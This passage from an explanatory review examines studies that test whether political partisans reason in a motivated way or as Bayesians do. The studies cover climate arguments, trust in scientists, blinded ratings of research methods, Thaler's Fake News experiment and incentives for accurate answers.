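*Bayesian or biased?* therefore measured beliefs before and after people received evidence, and compared the change with what Bayes' rule required. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans estimated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half the statements would flatter Democrats if true, and half would flatter Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Donald Trump. Participants then saw the word TRUE or FALSE for each statement, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three, and later estimated the likelihoods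 again.

The signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who thinks a statement is 60 percent likely to be true should be 75 percent sure of it after seeing TRUE. If she says 80 percent, she has moved 5 percentage points too far.

People who scored higher on a seven-question version of the cognitive reflection test generally ended up closer to the correct figure. The correlation between test scores and the size of people's errors in percentage points was modest (−0.20), and it was weaker when Tappin and colleagues measured errors as ratios.

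High scorers were close to the right answer whether or not a signal suited their party. Low scorers moved too little after signals that suited their party and too far after signals that did not. High scorers therefore moved further than low scorers after favorable signals and less far after unfavorable ones. Without the right answer for comparison, researchers could have mistaken this improvement for evidence that ability increases partisan bias.

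The evidence from a second study is less clear. Low scorers tended to adjust their beliefs too little after both welcome and unwelcome signals. High scorers adjusted more than low scorers after welcome signals, but not reliably more after unwelcome ones. A defender of Kahan could argue that ability helped people learn mainly from welcome signals. Tappin and colleagues see little evidence of magnified bias in either study, though this asymmetry deserves another test.

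The task also gave participants little to reason about. Kahan thinks that capable people defend their side by finding weaknesses in hostile evidence, but the evidence here was a single word with a known error rate, which left no weaknesses to find. The experiment shows that people who think carefully can combine a belief with new evidence fairly well, even in politics, but not how they respond to an argument they can criticize.

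### Judging climate arguments in a hurry

In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) varied how much people could think about real arguments. Their two studies had 1,007 and 1,266 American participants. Each participant read six arguments from a website that collects both sides of public debates, three supporting the scientific view of climate change and three opposing it, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100. One argument cited tree rings and ice cores to show that temperatures were rising unusually fast. Its counterpart cited studies that put twentieth-century warming within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. No participant saw both, and none of the arguments mentioned a party or politician.

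Some participants, chosen at random, had to answer within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. The others could take as long as they liked. Participants also stated their party preference and whether they thought human activity was changing the climate. In the second study, they answered these two questions before reading the arguments, so the arguments could not have affected those answers.

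If people reason to defend their party, extra time to think should drive Democrats and Republicans further apart, even when they hold the same beliefs about the climate. If people reason to check whether an argument fits what they already believe, extra time should instead separate those who accept human-caused climate change from those who reject it, whatever their party.

The results supported the second prediction. With time to think, people who accepted climate change agreed about 8 points less with the arguments against it, and people who rejected it agreed 10 to 13 points more. Republicans who accepted climate change agreed about 6 points less with those arguments, although party loyalty should have made them agree more. This comparison was possible because most Republicans in both studies accepted climate change.

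Once Bago and colleagues accounted for people's climate beliefs, time to think did not detectably increase the effect of party. The two estimates of the change were each about 1, in opposite directions, while the estimated increases in the effect of climate beliefs were 16 and 14 on the same scale. The margins of error for the party estimates were roughly 7 and 9, so the studies could have missed a modest effect.

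Neither prediction explains why extra time made no clear difference to how people judged the arguments *for* climate change. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard those arguments before and had already made up their minds about them. They asked another 4,733 people to rate how familiar the arguments were, and the ratings averaged 53 out of 100 for arguments supporting climate change and 42 for those against. Extra time strengthened the effect of prior beliefs more when an argument was less familiar.

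Bago and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were not defending their beliefs, since people should have stronger beliefs about familiar arguments and defend those beliefs harder. This inference is doubtful, because someone who has often heard an argument may already have a reply and need no extra time to produce it.

The time limit may have interfered with reading as well as reflection. In a pretest, people took about 27 seconds on average to read an argument, without any dots to remember. Many people in the hurried group probably didn't finish reading, or took in only part of what they read. People have to understand an argument before they can compare it with their beliefs, so some of the apparent effect of reasoning may be an effect of reading properly. This would also explain why time mattered most for unfamiliar arguments.

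### What people do with their prior beliefs

Relying on a prior belief is not always reasonable. Given more time, people who rejected climate change may have honestly asked whether a new argument made sense, or they may have looked for reasons to think they had been right. Bago and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations. They prefer the first because people also rely on prior beliefs when nothing is at stake, as in logic puzzles.

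Those puzzles show that people don't need a motive to rely on their beliefs. But relying on them in a logic puzzle, such as the one about cigarettes, is usually a mistake, so a person can want the truth and still give a belief too much weight. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three recent experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their evaluations of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

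Party loyalty could also have influenced what people believed about the climate before the study. Even after Bago and colleagues accounted for those beliefs, Republicans were less favourable than Democrats to arguments supporting climate change, relative to arguments against it, although this difference was borderline statistically significant in the second study. Loyalty may therefore affect people's first reactions, but the experiments count against the narrower claim that thinking makes people more partisan.

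More thought moved people who rejected climate change further from the scientific consensus, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to reduce the divide. But if people judge new arguments by what they already believe, teaching them accurate information should gradually improve their later judgments. On Kahan's account, that information might only help them defend their side.

### Disagreement about whom to believe

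People are unlikely to learn from a source they don't trust. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that the existing evidence for motivated reasoning is equally consistent with people trying to form accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. A Republican who dismisses a report by climate scientists may be protecting his identity, or he may sincerely think the scientists are unreliable.

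Druckman and McGrath's alternative can explain why the messenger matters. Bago and colleagues cite research in which information about the effects of climate change influenced Republican voters more when it came from Republican leaders. People who want the truth would respond this way if they trust those leaders more. But people who want to agree with their party would also respond this way, because a leader's approval makes the belief safe to hold.

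People's trust in a source affects how they judge its evidence, but the evidence can also change their trust. Suppose that honest scientists would agree almost unanimously that humans are causing warming 60 percent of the time if it is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. Biased scientists would agree 80 percent of the time in both cases. Ruth thinks there is a 60 percent chance that climate scientists are biased, and Owen thinks the chance is 10 percent. Both are undecided about whether humans are causing warming when they learn that almost all climate scientists agree that they are.

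By Bayes' rule, Owen should become 87 percent sure that humans are warming the planet, and Ruth only 60 percent sure. Both should also become more suspicious of the scientists, because bias makes near-unanimity more likely. Owen's estimate of the chance of bias should rise from 10 to 23 percent, and Ruth's from 60 to 80 percent. Both move in the same direction on both questions, but they end up 27 points apart on warming, where they had agreed.

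In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make inferences of this kind. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true. They also rated how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side were, where a biased scientist is one who would take a position whatever the evidence.

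The main results come from 847 people who received no other information. For each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists, their belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on average, or about 11 points between 50 and 97 percent agreement. Their ratings of the majority scientists' skill also rose by 0.15 points, and their ratings of those scientists' bias by 0.11. Democrats and Republicans started with very different views, with Republicans regarding dissenting scientists as more credible, but both groups' beliefs changed in broadly similar ways.

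This fits the example well and is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans simply resist whatever climate scientists say. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to real news, since everyone answered the same questions at five hypothetical levels of agreement, and some may have raised their ratings because they thought they were expected to.

About a quarter of participants became less convinced, on average, as agreement rose. When agreement went from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent lowered their belief. Such a small step should barely change anyone's opinion, and if people place a slider slightly differently each time, many will end up lower by accident. The drops therefore don't establish that near-unanimity looked like a conspiracy to these participants, though it may have.

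Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in people's opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill, accounted for about 45 percent of the effect of consensus on belief. In two further samples the figures were 40 and 9 percent, so the true size is very uncertain. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because people who become convinced that humans are warming the planet have a reason to think better of the scientists who told them so. It is hard to tell from the statistical model whether the trust or the belief came first.

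The remaining participants gave better evidence, because Orchinik and colleagues randomly assigned them to read one of two paragraphs about climate science before answering. The paragraph on the field's long history and foundations raised ratings of the skill of scientists in the majority by about 2 points out of 100, and belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points. The paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on that belief.

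These effects are small compared with the gap between the parties, although one paragraph could hardly undo years of distrust. They show that people will revise their opinion of scientists when they learn something relevant about them, but not why so many Republicans distrusted the scientists beforehand. Some may have good reasons and some may have picked up their distrust from people they had reason to trust, but others may distrust climate scientists because they dislike their findings.

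## Judging research before and after seeing its conclusion

If people distrust research because they dislike its findings, their opinion of a study should depend on whether they know what it found. Researchers can test this by asking some people to judge a study before they learn its result. Until recently, most researchers studying partisan bias instead followed the 1979 death penalty experiment and compared ratings of matched information that favoured one side or the other.

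### Pooling 51 experiments

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined the results of 51 such experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, to find out whether liberals or conservatives are more biased. They also surveyed 951 American visitors to a psychology website. Democrats thought the average Republican was far more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the opposite.

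Ditto and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles, book chapters and dissertations for experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it helps one's own political side. To qualify, an experiment had to vary which side the information favoured, keep everything else closely matched, and record whether participants leaned left or right. Participants had to be American and had to judge the information itself. This ruled out experiments that only asked for a general opinion afterwards, such as whether people now supported the death penalty, because that opinion should depend partly on what they thought before. Forty-eight articles qualified, but only 11 gave enough detail to compare liberals with conservatives. The researchers asked the authors for the missing data but could not get it in ten cases.

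In some of the experiments, participants rated the methods of an invented study. In others they approved or disapproved of a politician's behaviour, or said whether they supported a policy. For example, Cohen (2003) showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policy and told them that either most Democrats or most Republicans in Congress strongly supported it. Participants from both parties liked the policy more when told that their own party supported it.

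Partisan bias, measured as the correlation between how politically welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it, averaged 0.245, which is equivalent to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the welcome version judged it more favourably than about 69 percent of those who saw the unwelcome one. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

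The pooled results are evidence against the view that conservatives are especially biased, at least in this kind of judgment. They fit the view that everyone defends their core commitments, and that liberals and conservatives differ only in what those commitments are. They don't show whether the two sides are equally selective about which news they read or what they remember.

### Baron and Jost's objections

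The psychologists Baron and Jost published a critique of the meta-analysis. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) lists three objections and replies to each.

One objection is that the experiments covered a small and unrepresentative set of topics, which researchers chose partly because they expected both sides to be biased about them. Ditto answers that the topics included abortion, immigration, taxes, health care and global warming, and that most of the researchers weren't trying to compare liberals with conservatives. Liberal researchers, who are the majority in psychology, might also have picked topics that made conservatives look worse. Nobody knows which way the choice of topics biased the results, and a fair sample would require a list of all political topics, which would be hard to draw up.

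Baron and Jost also dispute the claim that social psychology favours liberals. They think the field is more prone to false equivalence between the two sides. Ditto replies that psychologists should guard against both errors.

The remaining objection, which matters most here, is Baron and Jost's argument that the experiments measured rational updating instead of bias, because it is reasonable to judge new information by what one already believes. Ditto answers that Bayes' rule does not specify how to arrive at a likelihood ratio, and that someone who judged evidence only by how well it fitted their beliefs would never learn that they were wrong. He adds that psychologists treat similar results in other fields as proof of bias. If people give an essay a lower mark when they think a woman wrote it, few would call the difference rational. He also reports that laypeople regard results like those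 in the meta-analysis as evidence of bias.

These replies don't fully answer the objection. A person who relied only on prior beliefs could not learn, but a careful reasoner relies on them partly, as Ruth did when she distrusted a surprising study of the death penalty and still moved towards its finding. The essay comparison is also imperfect, because the author's sex is no evidence of the quality of an essay the marker can read, whereas a very surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong. And many of the experiments did not measure judgments of quality. A Democrat who likes a welfare policy better after learning that Democrats in Congress support it may think that those politicians understand welfare and share her aims.

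Pooling the experiments cannot solve this problem. Averaging reduces chance errors, because results that are too high tend to offset results that are too low. But if prior beliefs raise the result in every experiment, they raise the average too. Suppose that preferences alone would produce a correlation of 0.10 each time, and prior beliefs raise it to 0.245. Fifty-one experiments would then give a very precise estimate of 0.245, but we could not tell from it how much came from preferences. The similarity between liberals and conservatives does not distinguish preferences from prior beliefs either, because equally firm prior beliefs on both sides would also produce it. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* similarly criticizes earlier studies of whether people overrate evidence for conclusions they like, because those studies did not control for how believable the conclusions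 were to begin with.

### Rating the methods first

Jared Celniker, who had worked on the meta-analysis, tried a different design in a doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022). Celniker hid a study's result from some of the people judging its methods, borrowing the idea of blinding from other fields. Some orchestras, for example, audition musicians behind a screen so that the judges cannot see them.

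Four experiments had 4,010 participants in total. In the first, participants read a version of one of the 1979 studies, which compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with the death penalty and one without. They answered eight questions about the methods, such as whether ten pairs of states were enough and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime. Half of the participants, chosen at random, answered before they saw the result, and the other half answered after reading that murder rates were lower in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

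The blinded ratings are a benchmark because nobody can mark a study down for a result they haven't seen. If opponents of the death penalty just dislike comparisons between states, they should give low ratings whether or not they know the result. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if opponents who know the result give lower ratings than those who don't, knowing it must have caused the difference. The benchmark also shows whether people overrate welcome research or underrate unwelcome research. Researchers couldn't tell which by comparing ratings of two versions of a study if everyone saw the results.

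Celniker repeated the death penalty experiment with about twice as many people. The table gives the estimated average ratings of the methods, on a seven-point scale, for people whose belief that the penalty deters violent crime was much weaker than average, average, or much stronger than average.

| Belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before seeing the result | Rated after seeing the result |
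|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Strong | 5.19 | 5.32 |

People with different beliefs agreed about the methods until they learned what the study had found. After that, those who doubted deterrence rated the methods more than a point lower, while those who believed in it rated them only slightly higher. The pattern was much the same in the first experiment.

Another experiment asked people to rate the methods of a study on trigger warnings, which tell readers that distressing material is coming. The study found that the warnings did not reduce anxiety and might increase it. People who supported trigger warnings rated the methods lower if they knew this result, but the effect was much smaller. Their beliefs about whether the warnings work made no clear difference.

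The last experiment, with 2,002 people, used the meta-analysis itself as its material. Celniker told participants that it had found either liberals or conservatives to be about twice as biased as the other side, though it had actually found almost no difference. This time, even in the blinded group, people who felt warmer towards liberals rated the methods slightly higher. Celniker suspects that this reflects a general trust in science. Without the blinded group, some of this difference would have looked like a reaction to the result.

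Liberal-leaning participants rated the methods 0.81 points lower when they knew the result was unfavourable to liberals, and conservative-leaning participants rated them 0.59 points lower when they knew the result was unfavourable to conservatives. The difference was not statistically significant, so this experiment also gives no reason to think one side is more biased.

### What a Bayesian would do with the same study

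Celniker argues that someone who wants the truth would not judge a study's quality by its result, and that the gap between blinded and unblinded ratings therefore measures bias. But a Bayesian who trusted a study less after a surprising result would also produce a gap.

A careful reasoner loses more trust in a study over a surprising result than they gain from an expected one, so even the lopsidedness of the ratings is not a sign of motive. In the earlier example, a surprising result lowered Ruth's trust by 24 points, while an expected one raised it by only 12. The drop in Celniker's table is about eight times the rise, a much larger imbalance. But the people with weak beliefs were near the bottom of the scale, and those with strong beliefs were only a little above its middle, so the doubters had more reason to be surprised than the believers had to feel confirmed. In the last experiment,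 people who were more confident in their beliefs let them influence their unblinded ratings more, as a Bayesian should.

Some of Celniker's questions leave less room for this defence. The number of state pairs, for example, was ten whatever the study found, so a reader who thought that was enough beforehand should not change their mind much afterwards. Other questions were broader, such as how valid the results would be, and a surprising result can reasonably change the answers to those. Celniker averaged the answers to all eight questions. These rose and fell together, so many participants may have formed one overall impression of the study and used it to answer everything. That is careless, but people can do it without wanting a particular conclusion.

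Blinding therefore shows that knowing the result changes how people rate the methods. To tell whether this happens because they dislike the result or because they find it unlikely, researchers also need to compare people who have the same beliefs but different preferences.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

Before the death penalty and trigger warning experiments, participants said how strongly they supported the policy and how effective they thought it was. Celniker treated support as a measure of preference (what people want to be true) and perceived effectiveness as a measure of prior belief. In the last experiment, the corresponding questions were how warmly people felt towards each political side and which side they thought was more biased.

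A statistical model can estimate how much preferences matter among people with the same prior belief, and how much prior beliefs matter among people with the same preference. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings each accounted for, independently of the other, by influencing people who knew the result more strongly or differently than people who didn't.

| Experiment | People analysed | Preference alone | Prior belief alone |
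|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 466 | No clear effect | 2% |
| Trigger warnings | 463 | 1% | No clear effect |
| Death penalty, repeated | 912 | 1% | 2% |
| Which side is more biased | 1,762 | 2% | 2% |

In the two larger experiments, preference and prior belief each had a small separate effect. Another 10 to 12 percent of the variation was due to what preference and belief had in common, and no statistical model can divide that between them. Celniker and Ditto (2024) concluded from the four experiments in *Of preferences and priors* that preferences and prior beliefs independently biased people's judgments, and that this was evidence of politically motivated reasoning.

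If beliefs may properly affect trust in a study, only the preference column is evidence of motive. Even that evidence could be misleading, because the researchers measured beliefs imperfectly. Suppose that people's ratings depend only on how likely they really think it is that the death penalty deters crime, and not on their preferences. Suppose also that this belief has a correlation of 0.89 with answers to the survey question about it, and 0.85 with support for the penalty. The two answers would then have a correlation of 0.76 with each other, which is exactly what Celniker found in the repeated experiment. A model that included both would give preferences about two thirds as much weight as beliefs, only because preferences would reflect part of the belief that the survey question didn't measure.

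A perfect measure of belief would eliminate this false effect. Poor measurement can also make an effect look too small, because support for a policy is a crude measure of what people hope a study will find. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die may not care whether executions deter anyone. Nobody asked the participants which result they wanted, and better questions about their preferences might reveal a larger effect.

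The trigger warning experiment is the hardest to explain away. If support for the warnings were only a proxy for belief, the direct question about belief should have predicted people's ratings at least as well, but it did not predict them once the model included support. We would expect this if supporters disliked hearing that the warnings fail. But the effect was small, and the first death penalty experiment, with a sample of the same size, gave nearly the opposite result. We would learn more from a larger study of trigger warnings than from further argument about this one.

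Celniker also looked for signs of emotion by asking participants in the repeated death penalty experiment to report their feelings just before they rated the methods. These feelings explained at most about 6 percent of the effect of knowing the result. People may not have admitted to being annoyed, or a wish may influence judgment without producing noticeable emotion, but the motivational account would have more support if the annoyance had shown up. In this experiment, people who did well on the cognitive reflection test were slightly more influenced by their beliefs, but that difference did not reappear in the last experiment, which had nearly twice as many participants.

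### Ratings and changes of mind

Low ratings would matter most if they stopped people from learning. On average, though, participants' views moved towards what they had read, and those who rated the methods before seeing the result did not move clearly further in any of the four experiments. The exception was in the repeated death penalty experiment, where the people who most doubted deterrence moved a quarter of a point further on a seven-point scale if they rated the methods first.

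This is roughly what rational updating predicts. By the end, everyone had read the same description and the same result, so the order of the questions should not have affected what they believed. If people were criticising the methods to protect their opinions, having already rated the methods favourably should have made the unwelcome result harder to dismiss. For most people it apparently didn't, though they could have dismissed the result in some other way, such as by doubting the researchers.

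Celniker was puzzled to find something like this. Among people who disliked the result and had given the methods the same rating, those who rated them before seeing the result later found the study less credible than those who rated them afterwards. A simple explanation is that the earlier ratings did not yet reflect how surprising the result was. Someone who gives a study 5 out of 7 before seeing an unlikely result has more reason to lower their trust in it than someone who had already seen the result when they gave it a 5.

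### Measuring knowledge and tilt separately

Experiments like Celniker's compare groups, so they cannot show how biased a particular person is. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, tried to measure this by asking participants whether 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and crime in Germany were true or false. The correct answer suited the political left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. For example, the claim that emissions per person are significantly lower in Germany than in China is false, and rejecting it suits the left.

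The method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can detect something from how inclined they are to report it. Hubeny and colleagues used the same theory for their headlines. They compared how readily people accepted claims that favoured each side, whereas Stolp and colleagues compare how often people are *right* when the truth favours each side. They calculate two scores:

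accuracy = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

tilt = z(share correct where the truth suits the right) − z(share correct where the truth suits the left)

Here z is the same bell-curve conversion as in the headline study. Suppose two people each accept seven of ten true claims and three of ten false ones, so both have an accuracy of 1.05. One of them judges seven of the ten claims correctly on each side, so her tilt is 0. The other judges nine correctly when the truth suits the right and five when it suits the left, so his tilt is 1.28. They are equally accurate overall, but five of his six mistakes favour the right.

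In a sample of 1,359 Germans, people with more political knowledge tilted slightly more strongly in one direction or the other (a correlation of 0.15), and education made no difference. Someone who leaned left or right on climate tended to lean the same way on migration and crime (0.35), but the strength of the tilt on one subject barely predicted its strength on the other (0.10). This fits the earlier finding that bias depends more on the topic than on the person. Political values, such as concern about immigration or the environment, predicted the direction of the tilt considerably better than party loyalty did. Germany has many parties, so people can share values without sharing a party, which makes the two easier to tell apart than in the United States.

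The scores measure whether people can tell true claims from false ones, not whether they can tell strong evidence from weak, since nobody in these studies read any evidence. A person who follows environmental news will know more of the facts that suit the left, and so will have a left-leaning tilt even if they judge everything they read fairly. Stolp and colleagues also chose claims partly because left-wing and right-wing people had answered them differently in an earlier sample of 446. This is a sensible way to make the test sensitive, but it means the test can't be used to estimate how common the tilt is across political facts in general. The accuracy score was also unreliable, because a person's score on one half of the claims barely predicted their score on the other half. This makes the weak link between accuracy and tilt hard to interpret.

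Stolp and colleagues accept that their test does not show why people's answers favor their own side. Some participants may have known the correct answer but given the one that suited their side. The researchers suggest rewarding people for accuracy as one remedy.

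## Political beliefs when money rides on accuracy

People who answer survey questions without being paid lose nothing by favouring their own side. If a wrong answer costs them money, they have a reason to say what they really think. An economist has combined payments for accuracy with a design meant to stop prior beliefs from affecting the result.

### A message that should change nobody's trust

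In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) asked Americans to estimate politically charged numbers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants saw the 2008 rate, 54 murders and manslaughters per million people, and estimated the 2016 rate, which was 53. They had to give their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

Each person then read a message saying either that the answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which never did. A computer had picked the source at random. Participants did not know which source it had picked, and had to say how likely it was to be True News.

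Suppose Ruth guesses 60 and thinks the two sources are equally likely. The table divides 100 imaginary cases according to her beliefs. The last column shows what would change if the message compared the answer with the 2008 rate of 54 instead of her guess, and Ruth were 80 percent sure that the rate had risen.

| Truth | Source | Message | Compared with her median guess | Compared with 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
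| Above | True News | "Greater" | 25 | 40 |
| Above | Fake News | "Less" | 25 | 40 |
| Below | True News | "Less" | 25 | 10 |
| Below | Fake News | "Greater" | 25 | 10 |

When the message concerns Ruth's own median, True News sends 25 of the 50 "greater" messages and 25 of the 50 "less" messages. Ruth should therefore stay 50 percent sure that the source is True News, whichever message she reads. If she had started at 70 percent, she should stay at 70. When the message concerns the 2008 rate, True News sends 40 of the 50 "greater" messages, so she would be right to trust those messages more. In most experiments on political bias, prior beliefs can affect trust in this way. Thaler prevents this by having people choose a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.

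Thaler describes motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive

The motive term is 1 for a Bayesian, above 1 for someone who wants the message to be true, and below 1 for someone who doesn't. Because the likelihood ratio here is 1, only a motive can change how much a person following this rule trusts the source.

### Trust in friendly messages

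Thaler ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk in June 2018. The main analysis covers 897 people who passed attention checks and preferred one party to the other, 627 Democrats and 270 Republicans. Nine questions were on political subjects such as refugees, racial discrimination and gun laws, and a few were on neutral ones, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Everyone received $3 and could earn points towards a chance of a $10 bonus by guessing well and by judging the source well.

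On average, people thought a message that favoured their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that went against it (margin of error about 1 point). The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. Trust in neutral messages fell in between, which suggests that people both overrated welcome messages and underrated unwelcome ones. Age, education, income and religion made little difference once Thaler took party into account. A preregistered replication a year later gave similar results.

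People acted as if a welcome message had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and an unwelcome one about 0.8, when the correct ratio for both was 1. Owen made an error of about the same size in the earlier example, when he gave a study a weight of 2.5 instead of 3.

People also trusted false messages 6 points more than true ones on the political topics, but not on the neutral ones. Thaler's explanation is that the same wishes that make people welcome a message had already distorted their guesses. If a Republican's guess for the murder rate is too high because he wants Obama to have failed, a false message will say the rate is even higher, and he will like that message better than a true one.

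Half of the participants also guessed the number again after reading the message. Someone who thinks the message is equally likely to have come from either source learns nothing from it about the murder rate, and someone who trusts it more than that should be equally willing to follow it in either direction. But people followed messages that favoured their party more often than messages that did not. They were also more likely to follow a message that pointed away from the average guess than one that pointed towards it. Thaler concludes that beliefs can polarize without any information.

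This polarization was slight. Thaler scored each response as 1 if the person followed the message, 0 if they kept their guess and −1 if they went the other way. Scores were 0.12 higher for messages that favoured the person's party, but only 0.06 higher for messages that pointed away from the average. The scores don't measure how far people moved, so they don't show how much wider the range of guesses became.

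### What could still explain the result

Most rational explanations of biased judgments depend on what people already believe about the subject, or on a second question such as which experts to trust. Neither explains much here, because Ruth's guess already reflects her beliefs about the murder rate, and she has no reason to think that a randomly chosen source favours one party. A general tendency to cling to old beliefs, or to give new evidence too little weight, would affect her response to both messages equally.

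The design depends on people reporting their medians accurately. Suppose Ruth says 60 but, on reflection, thinks there is a 54.5 percent chance that the rate was higher. She should then give "greater" a 54.5 percent chance of coming from True News and "less" a 45.5 percent chance, a gap of 9 points. So an error too small for her to notice could produce the whole effect, if partisans' guesses were generally less partisan than their real beliefs. This might happen if they started from the figure of 54 in the question and adjusted too little.

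Thaler tested several versions of this objection. If people's guesses were too close to the average guess, the same pattern should have appeared on the neutral questions, but it did not. If the second page had prompted people to think again and find more support for their party, they might have spent longer on welcome messages, but they spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome ones. These checks make misreporting less likely, but they can't exclude a small error that occurs only on political questions.

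People may also have reported an average instead of a median. The two differ when beliefs are skewed, as when someone thinks the rate was probably near 55 but could have been 90. Thaler asked everyone for a lower and an upper bound, and in 32 percent of political answers the guess was exactly halfway between them, which suggests that those beliefs were not skewed. The bias was about the same for these answers. Some people may have taken "Fake News" to mean outlets hostile to their party, despite the instructions. The second guesses are evidence against this, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

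The payments were too small to discourage a little cheering. Someone who gave True News a probability *a* earned these points:

- 100 × (1 − (1 − *a*)²) if the source was True News
- 100 × (1 − *a*²) if it was Fake News

A person who thought the chances were even would earn 75 points by saying so. If she said 60 percent instead, she would earn either 84 or 64 points, an average of 74, and the lost point was worth a cent at most. Thaler replies that people who only wanted to support their party would already have done so in their first guess, and would have had no reason to move further in its favour afterwards. That is a fair point, although people who shaded their first guess to support their party may do the same with a later one.

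Thaler's setting also differs from ordinary life, where sources have reputations and messages contain reasons. It shows that political motives can influence people when the evidence is uninformative. Those motives may matter less when the evidence is strong, and Thaler expects precise information to bring even motivated reasoners closer together.

### Wishes and competing explanations

In politics, people usually hear several explanations of the same fact, and their wishes could affect which one they accept. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 193 students and no political content. In each round, a computer tossed a coin to choose one of two carts, each holding an urn labelled X and an urn labelled Y, and rolled a die to choose one of that cart's urns. It then drew a ball from the chosen urn, and the student estimated the chance that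 the urn was labelled X.

Each colour was evidence for one urn if the ball came from cart A and for the other if it came from cart B. In one problem, where X and Y were equally likely, 70 percent of the balls in cart A's urn X were purple, compared with 25 percent in its urn Y. On cart B, the figures were 35 percent for X and 85 percent for Y. A purple ball implies a 74 percent chance of X if it came from cart A, but only 29 percent if it came from cart B. A Bayesian averages the two to get 49 percent, giving somewhat more weight to cart B because it has more purple balls.

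Some students instead seemed to pick the cart that best fitted the ball and ignore the other. After a purple ball they would choose cart B and say 29 percent. After an orange ball they would choose cart A, which also implies 29 percent. They would therefore become less confident in X whichever ball was drawn, which breaks the rule that people who reason well cannot predict which way the evidence will move them.

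Each student did 27 rounds in which both urns paid the same and 27 in which urn X paid about 13 cents more. In every round, they could also win a prize for accurate estimates. Wanting the urn to be X raised students' estimates of the probability that it was X by 1.7 percentage points overall. Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesian, 33 as following the best-fitting urn, and 28 as hardly responding to the balls. The payment raised estimates by 8.4 points in the best-fit group and by only 0.5 points among the Bayesians, an effect small enough that it could be due to chance.

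Qiao proposes that wanting X makes the cart that favours X seem to fit better, so someone who relies on the best-fitting cart may switch carts and change their estimate abruptly. Seven students came close to the best-fit answers in the problem above when they had no reason to prefer X. When X paid more, six of them jumped to roughly the answers that the other cart implied. If Qiao is right, switching should also be more common when the two carts fit almost equally well, but the evidence for that was too weak to distinguish from chance.

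Students in the best-fit group reached extreme beliefs by ignoring one of two possible explanations, not because they wished for X. Even when both urns paid the same, their estimates were 29 points away from 50 percent on average, compared with 16 points among the Bayesians. In most of the problems, ignoring an explanation left them doubting X, so a slight preference for X would have made their estimates more moderate. A preference could produce an extreme belief in X only if it made them switch carts.

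The 8.4-point figure may be too high. Qiao used the rounds without a preferred urn both to classify students and as the baseline for measuring the effect. Students who happened to give low estimates for X in those rounds were more likely to be placed in the best-fit group, and would probably have given higher estimates next time anyway. Having 27 answers from each student limits this problem, which does not affect the overall figure of 1.7 points.

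### Paying partisans for correct answers

Survey respondents aren't paid for accuracy when they answer questions about political facts, and supporters of different parties often give very different answers. Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, more than 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) suspected that many partisans who give wrong answers like these know the right ones, or could work them out if they tried.

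Researchers asked representative samples of Americans factual questions about the economy in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. Some people, chosen at random, earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 or $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group was not paid but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Time limits made it hard to look up answers.

Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers wrong in a direction that favored the person's party, minus the share wrong in the other direction. Across both surveys, this bias was 11.5 percentage points without payment and 6.1 points with it. The table gives the 2008 results.

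| Group in 2008 | Errors favouring own party | Correct | Errors favouring the other party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38% | 33% | 28% | 10 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 35% | 34% | 32% | 3 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34% | 36% | 30% | 4 points |

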